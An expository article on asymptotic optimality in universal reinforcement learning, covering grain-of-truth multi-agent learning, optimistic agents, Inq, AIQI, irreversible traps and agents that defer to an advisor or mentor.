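In a game with several players, each player's environment consists of the rules and the other players. The guarantees apply only if this environment belongs to the player's class. If the other players are Bayesian learners too, the class must contain agents that reason about the same class. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this requirement a grain of truth.

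Small classes with this property can easily lose it when a strategy is added. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, consider the strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A Bayes-optimal reply to this class is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the Bayes-optimal reply is no longer in the class.

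*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class that contains all computable strategies as well as the Bayes-optimal ones. Its programs can consult a reflective oracle, which answers whether a given program, including one that itself consults the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above some number p. Suppose that a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p, which is 1/2 in this case, so it answers with a fair coin flip and the program outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability.

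Even with a grain of truth, Bayes-optimal players who do not know the game may never play it well. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 if the sides match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Leike and colleagues give each player a dogmatic prior, which makes it expect to receive nothing forever after if it departs from a fixed routine. The first player therefore repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads, so they earn 2/3 and 1/3 per step on average. Either could earn 1 at every step by adapting to the other.

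If all players are asymptotically optimal in mean over the new class, as Thompson samplers are, they approach equilibrium in every computable game, whether or not it is repeated. This means that for every ε > 0, the probability that a player could gain ε or more by changing strategy goes to zero. This result follows from applying the definition of optimality in mean to each player's own environment. In matching pennies, each player can secure an expected 1/2 by flipping a coin. Once neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, each expects at least 1/2 − ε. Their rewards add up to 1, so neither can expect more than 1/2 + ε.

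The players may still be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes, so their strategies may not form a subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion that requires good replies even after histories that never occur. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable for players who have to learn the game.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended this work. It proved that Bayes-optimal players who know the rules do approach equilibrium play in infinitely repeated games with computable rewards. The 2016 paper had presented this as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, that paper neither stated nor proved the result fully correctly.

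They confirmed the Thompson sampling result for unknown games, with the added condition that the prior weights must sum to exactly 1. The weights 2^(−K) that AIXI uses sum to less than 1, so a draw may fail to produce any environment, and a Thompson sampler cannot act without one. A Bayesian average still works with the missing weight. Rescaling the weights does not solve the problem in this setting, because no program can compute their sum.

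A computer can approximate the resulting strategies, but it cannot compute how close the approximation is. All players must also use the same reflective oracle, because the oracle determines how they randomise when two actions are equally good. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real players, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

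## Agents that reach strong asymptotic optimality

Under geometric discounting, Thompson sampling and BayesExp keep committing to long tests, and during each test the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value can become large again. A strongly optimal agent must avoid these large gaps at late times and still discover any reward it has missed. If its class of environments is finite, it can reach a point where no environments are left worth testing. In the class of all computable environments, it can explore with a probability that decreases towards zero.

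### Acting on the most favourable environment

In 2012, Sunehag and Hutter proposed an optimistic agent that needs no prior weights. For a finite class of deterministic environments, it works as follows.

1. Among the environments that agree with everything observed so far, it finds the one that offers the highest value under its own best policy.
2. It follows that policy until an observation or reward contradicts the chosen environment.
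3. It discards every environment that the new evidence contradicts, and returns to step 1.

Each disappointment removes at least the environment the agent was acting on and never removes the true one, so with m environments there are at most m − 1 disappointments. After the last one, the agent receives the rewards that its chosen environment predicts. The true environment was also a candidate, so its optimal value cannot be higher than that of the chosen environment. The agent is therefore optimal from then on, even if it has chosen the wrong environment.

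The chosen environment must also remain the most favourable one. Suppose another candidate offered more from some later step on. It would have given the same rewards up to that step, so a plan to act the same way until then and switch afterwards would already have looked better at the start. Sunehag and Hutter state the result for geometric discounting, but this argument works for any discount function that weights each reward by its absolute time step.

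The agent is deterministic, but Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem does not apply to it. Their proof requires an environment whose hidden reward becomes available only after the policy's last long test, and a finite class cannot contain such an environment for every policy.

Under geometric discounting, the gap can exceed ε only within one effective horizon before a disappointment. At other times the agent receives the promised rewards for the whole horizon. The number of steps with a gap above ε is therefore at most

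(m − 1) × ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ).

With 10 environments, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 830 steps, regardless of when the disappointments occur. The discount 1/(t(t+1)) gives no such bound, because the horizon at step t for ε = 0.01 is 99t steps. A disappointment at step 10,000 can therefore cause errors from step 100 on.

### A Bayes-optimal agent on the same class

In the safe-action example from the first section, the optimistic agent tries the second action at the first step, regardless of the prior probability a Bayesian would assign to that action giving a reward. If it receives no reward, it takes the safe action from then on.

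*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which exploring takes longer. Six cells lie in a row, and the agent starts in the leftmost one, where it receives 0 per step. Each of the next four cells gives −1. The last cell gives 1 in one environment and −1 in the other. At γ = 0.9, walking to the last cell and staying there has a normalised value of 0.31 if that cell gives 1. If it gives −1, walking there and back has a value of −0.61. A Bayes-optimal agent with equal prior weights therefore stays in the first cell forever, as it does for any γ below about 0.928. The optimistic agent walks to the last cell at once. If that cell gives −1, the agent receives −1 for nine steps on the way there and back, then stays in the first cell.

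A Bayes-optimal agent can be optimistic too if its mixture is favourable enough. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the agent is strongly optimal if, from some time on, the best value in the mixture is at least the optimal value in the true environment. By on-policy convergence, the agent's true value approaches its value in the mixture, so it cannot stay below the optimum. In the example, we can add a third environment in which the last cell gives a reward of 3. With equal weights, the walk is then worth 0.44 on average, so the agent starts walking.

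They also consider an agent that has several priors and acts on the most favourable one at each step. Only one of the priors has to be favourable enough at any given time. For a universal agent, they suggest choosing several universal machines that seem natural, so that the agent depends less on any one of them.

Such an agent violates the usual axioms of rational choice, which require an agent to accept a bet exactly when it rejects the opposite bet. These axioms lead to a single probability distribution. Sunehag and Hutter let the agent accept both sides, which leads to a set of distributions, any one of which can justify accepting a bet. They allow this because an agent may learn the outcome of a bet only by accepting it, and what it learns can raise its later earnings.

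They still call pure exploration irrational. If one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an agent that seeks information may test the first because its range is wider. An optimistic agent never does, because the first option's best return is below the second's worst. But it would choose a third option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 over both, whereas a Bayesian with uniform beliefs would choose the second.

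In the last section's bandit with a hundred uncertain arms, the optimistic agent pulls each uncertain arm once until it finds the good one. It loses about 50 units of reward on average, compared with about 1,400 for Thompson sampling.

### Noise and large classes

If rewards are random, a single observation rarely rules out an environment, so the agent discards an environment once the probability that environment assigns to the history falls below z times the highest probability that any environment assigns. The agent also chooses the most favourable remaining environment again at every step, because an environment can stop being the most favourable without being contradicted.

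The true environment falls that far behind any given rival with probability at most z. With m environments, the agent therefore keeps the true one with probability at least 1 − z(m − 1), and in that case the gap goes to zero. With 10 environments and z = 0.001, this probability is at least 99.1 percent, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than strong optimality.

The error bound grows in proportion to the number of environments, and no agent can do better in general. But in many classes, one observation can exclude many environments at once. Sunehag and Hutter describe such classes by laws, each of which predicts part of the next observation. Suppose the observation is a fixed list of 20 binary features. There are about a million possible lists, but only 40 laws, two for each feature. Twenty of the laws are true, and each disappointment refutes at least one of the 20 false ones, so there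 are at most 20 disappointments.

For countable classes, Sunehag and Hutter let the agent add new environments gradually. Since this agent is still deterministic, it cannot be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments.

### An agent that explores when it expects to learn

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed that a randomised agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Their agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, usually takes the Bayes-optimal action. At every step it has some chance of exploring instead, and that chance is higher when it expects to learn more.

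Inq explores by means of expeditions. An m-step expedition is the plan for m steps with the highest expected information gain, measured as in BayesExp. For every length m, and every k from 0 to m − 1, Inq considers the m-step expedition that began k steps ago. It takes the next action of that expedition with probability

min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × the expedition's expected information gain at its start },

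where η is a constant. The upper limits add up to 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/6 for two-step expeditions and 1/12 for three-step expeditions, and to 1 over all lengths.

In the safe-action example with a prior weight of 1 percent, one trial has an expected information gain of 0.056. With η = 1, one-step expeditions alone lead Inq to try the second action within about 18 steps on average, compared with 319 for BayesExp and about 5,800 for Thompson sampling in the last section.

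The exploration probability can also rise again. In the earlier class where action 1 starts to give reward at an unknown step, or never does, a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 never tries the action again after a failure at step 100. For Inq, the expected information gain of another trial is about 0.001 right after that failure, but it rises to 0.05 by step 1,000 if Inq has not tried again, because the action may have started to give reward in the meantime. After a failure at step 10,000, the gain of a single trial never rises above about 0.001, because little probability remains that the action will ever give reward.

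A simpler agent might explore at random with probability 1/t at step t. Cohen and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper why this can fail. Suppose exploring reveals something only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After step 1,000, the expected number of times the agent explores at such steps is only about 0.002, so it will probably learn nothing more. Decreasing the probability more slowly helps here but fails if the opportunities are rarer. Inq's probability of exploring depends on what it could learn by exploring at that moment, so it rises when such an opportunity comes.

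Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a six-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition six times in a row, which has a probability of at most 4 × 10^(−15) from any given start. Other expeditions that begin along the way can lead to the same actions. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because committing would make the value drop sharply at the start of every long expedition. In the locked-door example, a Thompson sampling agent in the side room has already decided to go on to the door, whereas Inq decides again at each step and will most likely go straight home.

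### Why exploration fades and the gap closes

The entropy of the prior limits how much information Inq can expect to gain, as it does for BayesExp. This entropy must be finite, so Cohen and colleagues use prior weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K), which fall slightly faster with program length K than AIXI's weights do.

Let ρ be the probability of taking the next action of an m-step expedition. Inq completes the expedition with probability ρ^m, and the expedition's expected information gain is at least ρ/η. Each opportunity therefore contributes at least ρ^(m+1)/η to the information Inq expects to gain. Since the total is finite, the sum of ρ^(m+1) over all steps is finite with probability 1, and ρ goes to zero. The upper limits on long expeditions ensure that the total probability of exploring also goes to zero.

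When the most informative m-step plan can provide little new information, the same is true of every other m-step plan. The forecasts for all these plans then become correct, because the posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive number.

With γ = 0.95, 99 percent of the discount weight falls within the first 90 steps. Once the forecasts for all 90-step plans are accurate, the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal in the true environment. Inq follows that policy for most of its horizon. If its chance of exploring is 0.0001 per step, it takes the Bayes-optimal action 90 times in a row with probability 99.1 percent. The gap between Inq's value and the optimal value therefore goes to zero with probability 1.

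Both parts of this argument require a bounded horizon. The forecasts become accurate for plans of any fixed length, but the proof does not cover plans that get longer over time. Under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), Inq's horizon at step 10,000 is 990,000 steps. With the same chance of exploring at that step, Inq would almost certainly depart from the Bayes-optimal policy somewhere within that horizon.

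Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq is not strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon. More tentatively, they suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

### What randomness makes possible

In Lattimore and Hutter's proof, a deterministic policy that begins a long run of "down" is certain to complete it, so the gap includes the whole loss. A randomised agent may have only a small chance of making such a run. If the run would lower the value by 1/8 and its probability is 1 in 1,000, it adds only about 0.0001 to the gap. The probability can go to zero slowly enough that the agent still makes infinitely many runs, so there is no last run after which an environment's reward could go undiscovered.

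Inq is not computable, and randomness does not help computable policies in the same way. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification of Lattimore and Hutter's argument also covers computable policies that use random numbers. For example, if there are two actions, an environment can calculate the policy's action probabilities to within 0.01 and reward only the less likely action. The policy's expected reward is then at most 0.51 at every step, out of a possible 1, so it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. This answers the question that Lattimore and Hutter had left open.

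A computer can run Inq for smaller classes, such as finite ones. Cohen and colleagues compared an approximate version with BayesExp and Thompson sampling on grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. One cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered the cell. They averaged the results of 50 simulations, with γ = 0.99 and η = 1. Each agent planned six steps ahead, using 600 sampled continuations.

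On the smaller grid, the three agents performed similarly. On the larger one, Inq matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling likely did worse because it acts at random when it draws an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away, and at most 85 of the 400 cells are within six steps of any given cell. Inq and BayesExp, by contrast, can always gain information from the nearest unvisited cells.

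This is weak evidence that Inq has a special advantage. Exploring a grid well only requires visiting new cells, which BayesExp does equally well. The six-step limit also rules out long expeditions, and at γ = 0.99 six steps contain only 6 percent of the discount weight.

### Predicting returns instead of the environment

All the agents above use models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), that instead learns to predict its own returns. A return is the normalised discounted reward over the next H steps.

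At each step, AIQI predicts the return from taking each available action and then continuing as usual. With probability τ it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected return. It makes its predictions with a Bayes mixture of rules, each of which gives a probability distribution over returns for any history and action. AIQI rounds returns down to multiples of 1/M so that the number of possible returns is finite.

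The return from step t is known only H steps later. AIQI therefore cycles through N separate mixtures, where N is at least H. Each mixture makes a prediction every N steps, so the results of all its earlier predictions are known by the time it makes the next one.

The main assumption is a grain of truth, which means that each mixture must contain the rule that correctly predicts AIQI's returns. These returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictions, so the class has to contain a rule that describes the agent itself. Kim and Lee meet this requirement with the reflective oracles from the last section, and assume that the environment also belongs to the class of processes that such an oracle can handle.

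AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that, with probability 1, its gap eventually stays below any number larger than ε. For a smaller ε we need a different AIQI, with other parameters. The gap of a single AIQI does not generally go to zero, because it never stops choosing random actions at the rate τ. Lattimore and Hutter's construction rules out even this weaker guarantee for deterministic policies if ε is below 1/8. (Kim and Lee put the limit at 1/4, but that proof gives a gap of 1/4 only for policies that stop making long tests.)

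### From one-step gaps to the whole gap

AIQI improves only its next action. Its one-step gap is the value it would gain by taking the best action now and then returning to its usual policy. Even if this gap is zero, the policy's value may be far below the optimal value. For example, suppose an agent always chooses "up" for a reward of 1/2, while six consecutive "down" actions would unlock a reward of 1. A single "down" only loses reward, so the one-step gap is zero, although the optimal policy is worth 0.74 at γ = 0.95.

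Kim and Lee therefore also look at the histories that better actions would produce. The whole gap at any history is at most the one-step gap there plus γ times the expected whole gap one step later, after the action for which the optimal policy's advantage is greatest. Applying this L times gives

whole gap ≤ γ^L + the sum of γ^l × (expected one-step gap after l such steps), for l = 0 to L − 1.

If these one-step gaps are all at most δ, the whole gap is at most γ^L + δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, one-step gaps of 0.001 can add up to 0.02, and with γ = 0.99 they can add up to 0.1.

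The one-step gaps must be small even on histories that AIQI may rarely produce, such as those with five steps of "down" in a row. With two actions, the constant exploration rate τ gives each action a probability of at least τ/2 at every step, so any sequence of L actions has a probability of at least (τ/2)^L. On-policy convergence makes AIQI's predictions accurate for all action sequences with at least that probability, including the rare ones.

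For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, Kim and Lee's theorem allows τ = 0.0005, so AIQI picks a random action once in 2,000 steps. Each return covers 149 steps and has 2,000 possible values, and AIQI uses 226 mixtures. Of the permitted gap of 0.1, the cutoff γ^L accounts for 0.02, while rounding, the limited horizon and random actions together account for 0.06. This leaves 0.02 for prediction errors. Because some of the relevant action sequences are so improbable, the proof requires forecasts accurate to about 10^(−281) to stay within that 0.02. The proof therefore gives no useful estimate of how long AIQI needs to reach the permitted gap.

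The proof extends to discount functions whose weights eventually shrink by at least a constant factor at every step, which keeps the horizon bounded. Kim and Lee also apply the proof to Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts both its environment and its own actions. With constant random exploration, Self-AIXI is ε-optimal without the strong assumptions in its original proof.

### Near-optimality in the mixture

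If an agent eventually becomes ε-optimal in every environment of a class, it also eventually comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value in the mixture. The optimal value in the mixture is at most the posterior-weighted average of the optimal values in the individual environments, so the agent's shortfall in the mixture is at most the posterior-weighted average of its shortfalls in those environments. Its shortfall eventually falls to ε or less in each environment that keeps a positive weight, and the total weight of the other environments goes to zero.

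The converse is false. AIXI has no shortfall in the mixture, but its value in the true environment can stay 1/2 below optimal forever. The result also applies to Inq, with ε replaced by zero. Inq makes tests that sacrifice too much expected reward to be Bayes-optimal, but its shortfall in the mixture still becomes negligible in the long run.

AIQI and AIXI still differ when another policy has chosen the past actions. Kim and Lee describe an environment made of short episodes. At the end of an episode, the agent gets a reward of 1 if every action was 1, and 0 if it started with action 1 but later took another action. Any other first action leads to a small reward, say 0.3. Suppose the past policy, after starting with action 1, completed the sequence only 15 percent of the time. AIQI then learns that starting with action 1 has a value of 0.15 and avoids it, because it predicts returns under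 the policy that produced the data. If the class contains only this environment, AIXI plans with the true model and always takes action 1.

Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI on a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a simple form of poker and a 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each. It earned more reward in the same computing time than a Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI, mainly because it does not simulate the future before acting. AIQI learned from 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the AIXI approximation. With much more computing time, the AIXI approximation can also reach optimal performance on these tasks.

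### Class, horizon and randomness

| Agent | Class | Discount function | Randomness | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, deterministic environments | Finite | Any | None | Exactly zero after finitely many steps |
| Optimistic, stochastic environments | Finite | Geometric | None | Goes to zero with probability at least 1 − z(m − 1) |
| Inq | Countable, with a finite-entropy prior | Bounded horizon | Fades to zero | Goes to zero with probability 1 |
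| AIQI | Return-predictors, including the correct one for AIQI itself | Bounded horizon | Constant rate τ | Eventually at most about ε, with probability 1 |

The proofs for Inq and AIQI need a bounded horizon, whereas Hutter's theorem on Bayes-optimal agents in ergodic processes needs a horizon that grows without bound. With a bounded horizon, each exploratory step always accounts for a substantial share of the value, so Inq has to make these steps less and less likely.

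## Heaven, hell and the cost of trying everything

The agents in the last section become nearly optimal because they keep testing actions that might be better. If some actions have permanent consequences, an agent can lose all later reward through a single test. Greater patience does not reduce this loss, and the definitions of asymptotic optimality do not count it.

### A choice without a way back

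Hutter described the simplest case in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0, and nothing it does later can change its rewards. In one environment, action 1 leads to heaven and action 0 to hell, while in the other the actions are swapped.

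Suppose a policy takes action 1 with probability p. Its value is p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, while an agent that knew the environment would get 1 in both. The policy therefore loses 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These losses add up to 1, so every policy loses at least 1/2 in one of the two environments. This holds for every discount function, because the rewards after the first action never change.

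By contrast, in a bandit where one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, a wrong first pull loses only 1 − γ, because it shows the player which lever is better. If the player chooses the first lever by a coin flip, the expected loss is (1 − γ)/2 whichever lever is better, and it vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The same contrast appears when the agent can refuse to choose. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and a gate leads to heaven with probability q and otherwise to hell. Passing the gate has value q, and waiting before passing it has a value between 0.5 and q. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore passes the gate only if q is at least 0.5, however little it discounts future rewards. If the agent could turn back after one step, this would be the bandit with one untried arm, where the threshold falls towards zero as discounting weakens.

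| γ | Lowest worst-case loss, two levers | Lowest worst-case loss, heaven and hell | Threshold for trying an arm | Threshold for passing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.5 |

The heaven-and-hell class is not learnable because the loss from the first step does not go to zero as γ approaches 1. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar pair of environments and notes that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them.

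### Optimal in hell

From step 2 on, no policy can improve on what the agent already receives, so the gap is zero in both heaven and hell. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, although no family of policies learns the class.

Hutter accepted this deliberately. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proposes to count the steps at which AIXI's action differs from the best one, given the history AIXI has produced. A wrong first action then counts as one error, even if it forfeits all later rewards. Hutter considers this fairer because one should not blame an agent too much for a single wrong decision made with too little information.

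Cohen and colleagues concede in their paper on Inq that an agent that destroys itself at the first step, and gets no reward afterwards, is asymptotically optimal "but not very useful". They still think it reasonable to ask an agent to make the best of whatever situation it is in. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reject this standard for high-stakes tasks. They compare the agent with a reference policy that starts in the same state but then follows its own trajectory. If the reference policy goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret after T steps is T − 1.

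In the gate example, asymptotic optimality requires the agent to risk hell. If the gate leads to heaven, an agent that always takes the safe action has a gap of 0.5 forever. To be asymptotically optimal in any of the three senses, an agent must therefore pass the gate with probability 1 in that environment. Until it does, it sees the same things as it would if the gate led to hell, so it also passes with probability 1 in the hell environment. The prior doesn't affect this argument, so the agent must go through even if the gate leads to heaven with a probability of only one in a million. *AIXIjs* (2017) makes the more general point that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent cannot be asymptotically optimal unless it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into traps.

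### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that something similar happens in much more complicated environments. Their main theorem concerns an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all environments with computable probabilities. If the true environment meets one condition, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

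An event is a set of infinite histories, such as those in which the agent destroys itself. It is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. Formally, there must be a computable policy, a number of steps k, a probability ε > 0 and a type of situation that a program can recognise. Situations of this type must occur infinitely often, and following the policy for k steps from each one must cause the event with probability at least ε. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible.

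The true environment must satisfy the No Heaven Assumption, meaning that the agent's value does not approach 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, for example at every second step.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself, so losing those means entails a huge loss of capacity. They add that "incapacitated" does not suit a chess program, which never had such means. The theorem does not depend on how destruction is defined, and it also covers harmless events. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

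A version of the result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but the opportunities must make up a positive share of all steps. An opportunity that comes only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not count.

### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof relies on a lemma about recognisable situations that keep recurring. For any such situation, any computable policy and any number m, a strongly optimal agent must infinitely often follow that policy for m steps from that situation.

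Suppose that m = 1 and the agent tries some action in the situation seven times and then never again. A second environment is identical to the true one until the eighth trial and gives a reward of 1 from then on. Its program is the true environment's program plus a counter, so it also belongs to the class. The agent observes the same things in both. But each time the situation recurs in the second environment, the optimal value is 1, while the agent's value eventually stays below, say, 0.9. The gap is at least 0.1 infinitely often, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

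For longer policies, the proof adds one step at a time. If the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from completing all m. A second environment can then give a reward of 1 forever for taking that last step. Because this reward is always one step away, the proof works for every discount function.

The theorem follows because, if destruction stays accessible, the agent follows the dangerous policy infinitely often and destroys itself with probability at least ε each time. At ε = 0.01, its chance of surviving is at most 37 percent after 100 trials and 0.004 percent after 1,000. The destruction is accidental, since the agent tries the policy only to find out whether it might lead to high reward.

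### Ways around the theorem

If the true environment contains a heaven, an agent that reaches it can stop exploring without losing anything. But Cohen and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not a heaven is accessible. AIQI does too, because it takes random actions at a constant rate.

An agent may also survive because destruction becomes inaccessible. A commentator who summarized the paper online thought this unlikely and therefore expected the agent to destroy itself. But the formal definition is broader than the word "incapacitated" suggests. Suppose the n-th dangerous trial is fatal with probability 1/(n + 1)². The agent then survives all its trials with probability 1/2. Because no fixed ε > 0 bounds the danger from below, destruction counts as inaccessible, even though every trial carries some risk and the agent has lost no abilities.

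The lemma also requires the class to include the second environment, with its sudden eternal reward. A reader of the paper objected that the class includes universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that we know this will not happen, so we can act optimally without such exhaustive exploration. One of the paper's authors replied that we are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force us to choose between destroying ourselves and giving up knowledge, possibly along with good policies.

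### Declining the risk

A Bayes-optimal agent does not have to go through the gate. If the gate leads to heaven with probability one in a million, staying with the safe action has an expected loss of 0.0000005, compared with about 0.5 for going through immediately. Judged by average reward over the prior, the asymptotically optimal agent makes a terrible choice. One of the researchers who proved the theorem remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous opportunity.

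The problem is that the agent's choices now depend entirely on its prior. In an online debate, Kosoy described a panel with two buttons, one for heaven and one for hell, and asked which assumption could exclude such cases from a learnable class. Another participant replied that none should. They argued that asymptotic optimality suits bounded problems, but that an agent making decisions about the course of a civilisation should use a fixed prior, as AIXI does, without being required to succeed in a broad class of environments.

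Kosoy objected that a Bayesian agent with a simple prior can be paranoid. If the agent considers it plausible enough that lifting its left arm leads to hell, it never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise, much like an agent with a dogmatic prior. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions did not know enough physics to rule out a catastrophe, yet their optimism served them well. Kosoy concluded that a theory of intelligence should explain why an agent works well in our world, rather than rely on a lucky choice of prior. The other participant thought that evolution could explain this, because it tries many priors and keeps those that work.

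### Traps an agent can learn to avoid

Most reinforcement learning research avoids the problem by assuming that traps do not exist, or by occasionally returning the agent to its starting state. Cohen and colleagues warn that relying on these assumptions is dangerous when they are false. An algorithm built for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one built for ergodic environments ignores the very failures that are catastrophic. Kosoy adds that algorithms with sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

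A trap is, roughly, an action that lowers the long-run value the agent can expect, so an irreversible change is not necessarily a trap. Kosoy gave this definition in the online debate after a participant objected that excluding traps would exclude every world with a second law of thermodynamics. If the agent can neither avoid nor escape a final state, the actions that lead there are not traps.

A class can also contain traps and still be learnable. This happens if the heaven-and-hell pair includes a sign that takes one step to read, gives no reward and shows which action leads to heaven. An agent that reads the sign first loses only 1 − γ. With equal prior weights, a Bayes-optimal agent reads it whenever γ is above 1/2. Thompson sampling never reads it, just as it never pulls the arm that only shows which other arm is good, so it ends up in hell with probability 1/2 at every γ.

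Thompson sampling, which fails here, is easy to compute for a finite set of finite Markov decision processes because it only has to solve each process separately. By contrast, Kosoy argues that finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, so no known algorithm does it quickly in general. Kosoy also suspected that even approaching Bayes-optimality in the long run is hard for some classes, but had no proof.

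According to Kosoy, even checking whether a prior with traps is learnable is NP-hard, so it makes sense to look for special cases that are easier to check. In one proposal, each hypothesis marks some actions as safe, including at least one optimal action in every state. The agent begins with actions that all its hypotheses mark as safe. As its observations rule out hypotheses, it becomes certain that more actions are safe and can explore those next. The commentator who summarised the theorem on destruction gave the example of people trying a new food without knowing whether they will like it, but with good reason to think it is not poisonous.

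Whether a prior contains traps depends on how we divide it into hypotheses. In another of Kosoy's examples, action A leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.5, and otherwise they lead to hell. If we treat this as a single stochastic environment, A is optimal and an agent that takes it loses nothing. We can also treat it as a mixture of deterministic environments, in which the results of A and B are fixed but unknown. If the two results are independent, A leads to hell and B to heaven with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. An agent that takes A then has an expected loss of 0.15, and this class of environments is not learnable.

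The Bayes-optimal agent takes A under both descriptions, because the mixture is the same. The only difference is that in the second, the agent is compared with someone who knows the outcomes in advance. Regret, learnability and asymptotic optimality all depend on which description is used, so an agent cannot tell from its mixture alone whether it faces a trap.

### Asking for help

If the agent cannot find out safely which actions are fatal, someone else may already know. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets the agent hand over any decision to an advisor, whose action the agent then observes. The agent has a finite number N of hypotheses, each of which describes both a finite Markov decision process and the advisor's policy. Under every hypothesis, the advisor must meet two requirements:

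- It never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run.
- In every state, it takes an action that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1 with a probability greater than some ε > 0.

For γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that there is a policy whose normalised loss from the first step, in every one of the N environments, is at most

C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

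where A is the number of actions, τ measures how costly a repairable mistake can be, and C is a constant. The number of delegations grows roughly like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1/(1 − γ), the agent's time scale, becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the loss falls tenfold and the number of delegations rises only about tenfold.

The agent is a cautious Thompson sampler. It draws a hypothesis and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for a while. It drops hypotheses whose posterior weight becomes very small, and takes an action itself only if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. In the heaven-and-hell pair, the advisor takes only action 1 under one hypothesis and only action 0 under the other. Neither action meets the condition, so the agent delegates, and the advisor takes it to heaven.

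The advisor does not have to be good at the task. In a bandit with ten levers, only one of which gives any reward, an advisor that pulls levers at random meets both requirements for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated would get a tenth of the maximum reward on average, whereas Kosoy's agent learns to pull the rewarding lever. But its policy depends on γ, so the guarantee again applies to a family of agents, one for each γ, rather than to one agent over time.

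*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the restriction to finite processes and hypotheses. Its agent collects the environments it considers most probable until their total weight exceeds a fraction β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. The agent defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. If discounting is geometric and the true rewards never fall below some positive number, the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

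Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent probably never causes an unprecedented event on its own, provided the event is not too complex for the class. For any such event, some environment behaves like the true one until the event happens and gives reward 0 forever after. Such environments keep an agent with a dogmatic prior from exploring, and Cohen and Hutter use them as a safeguard. As long as one stays among the agent's most probable environments, the agent expects no reward from causing the event.

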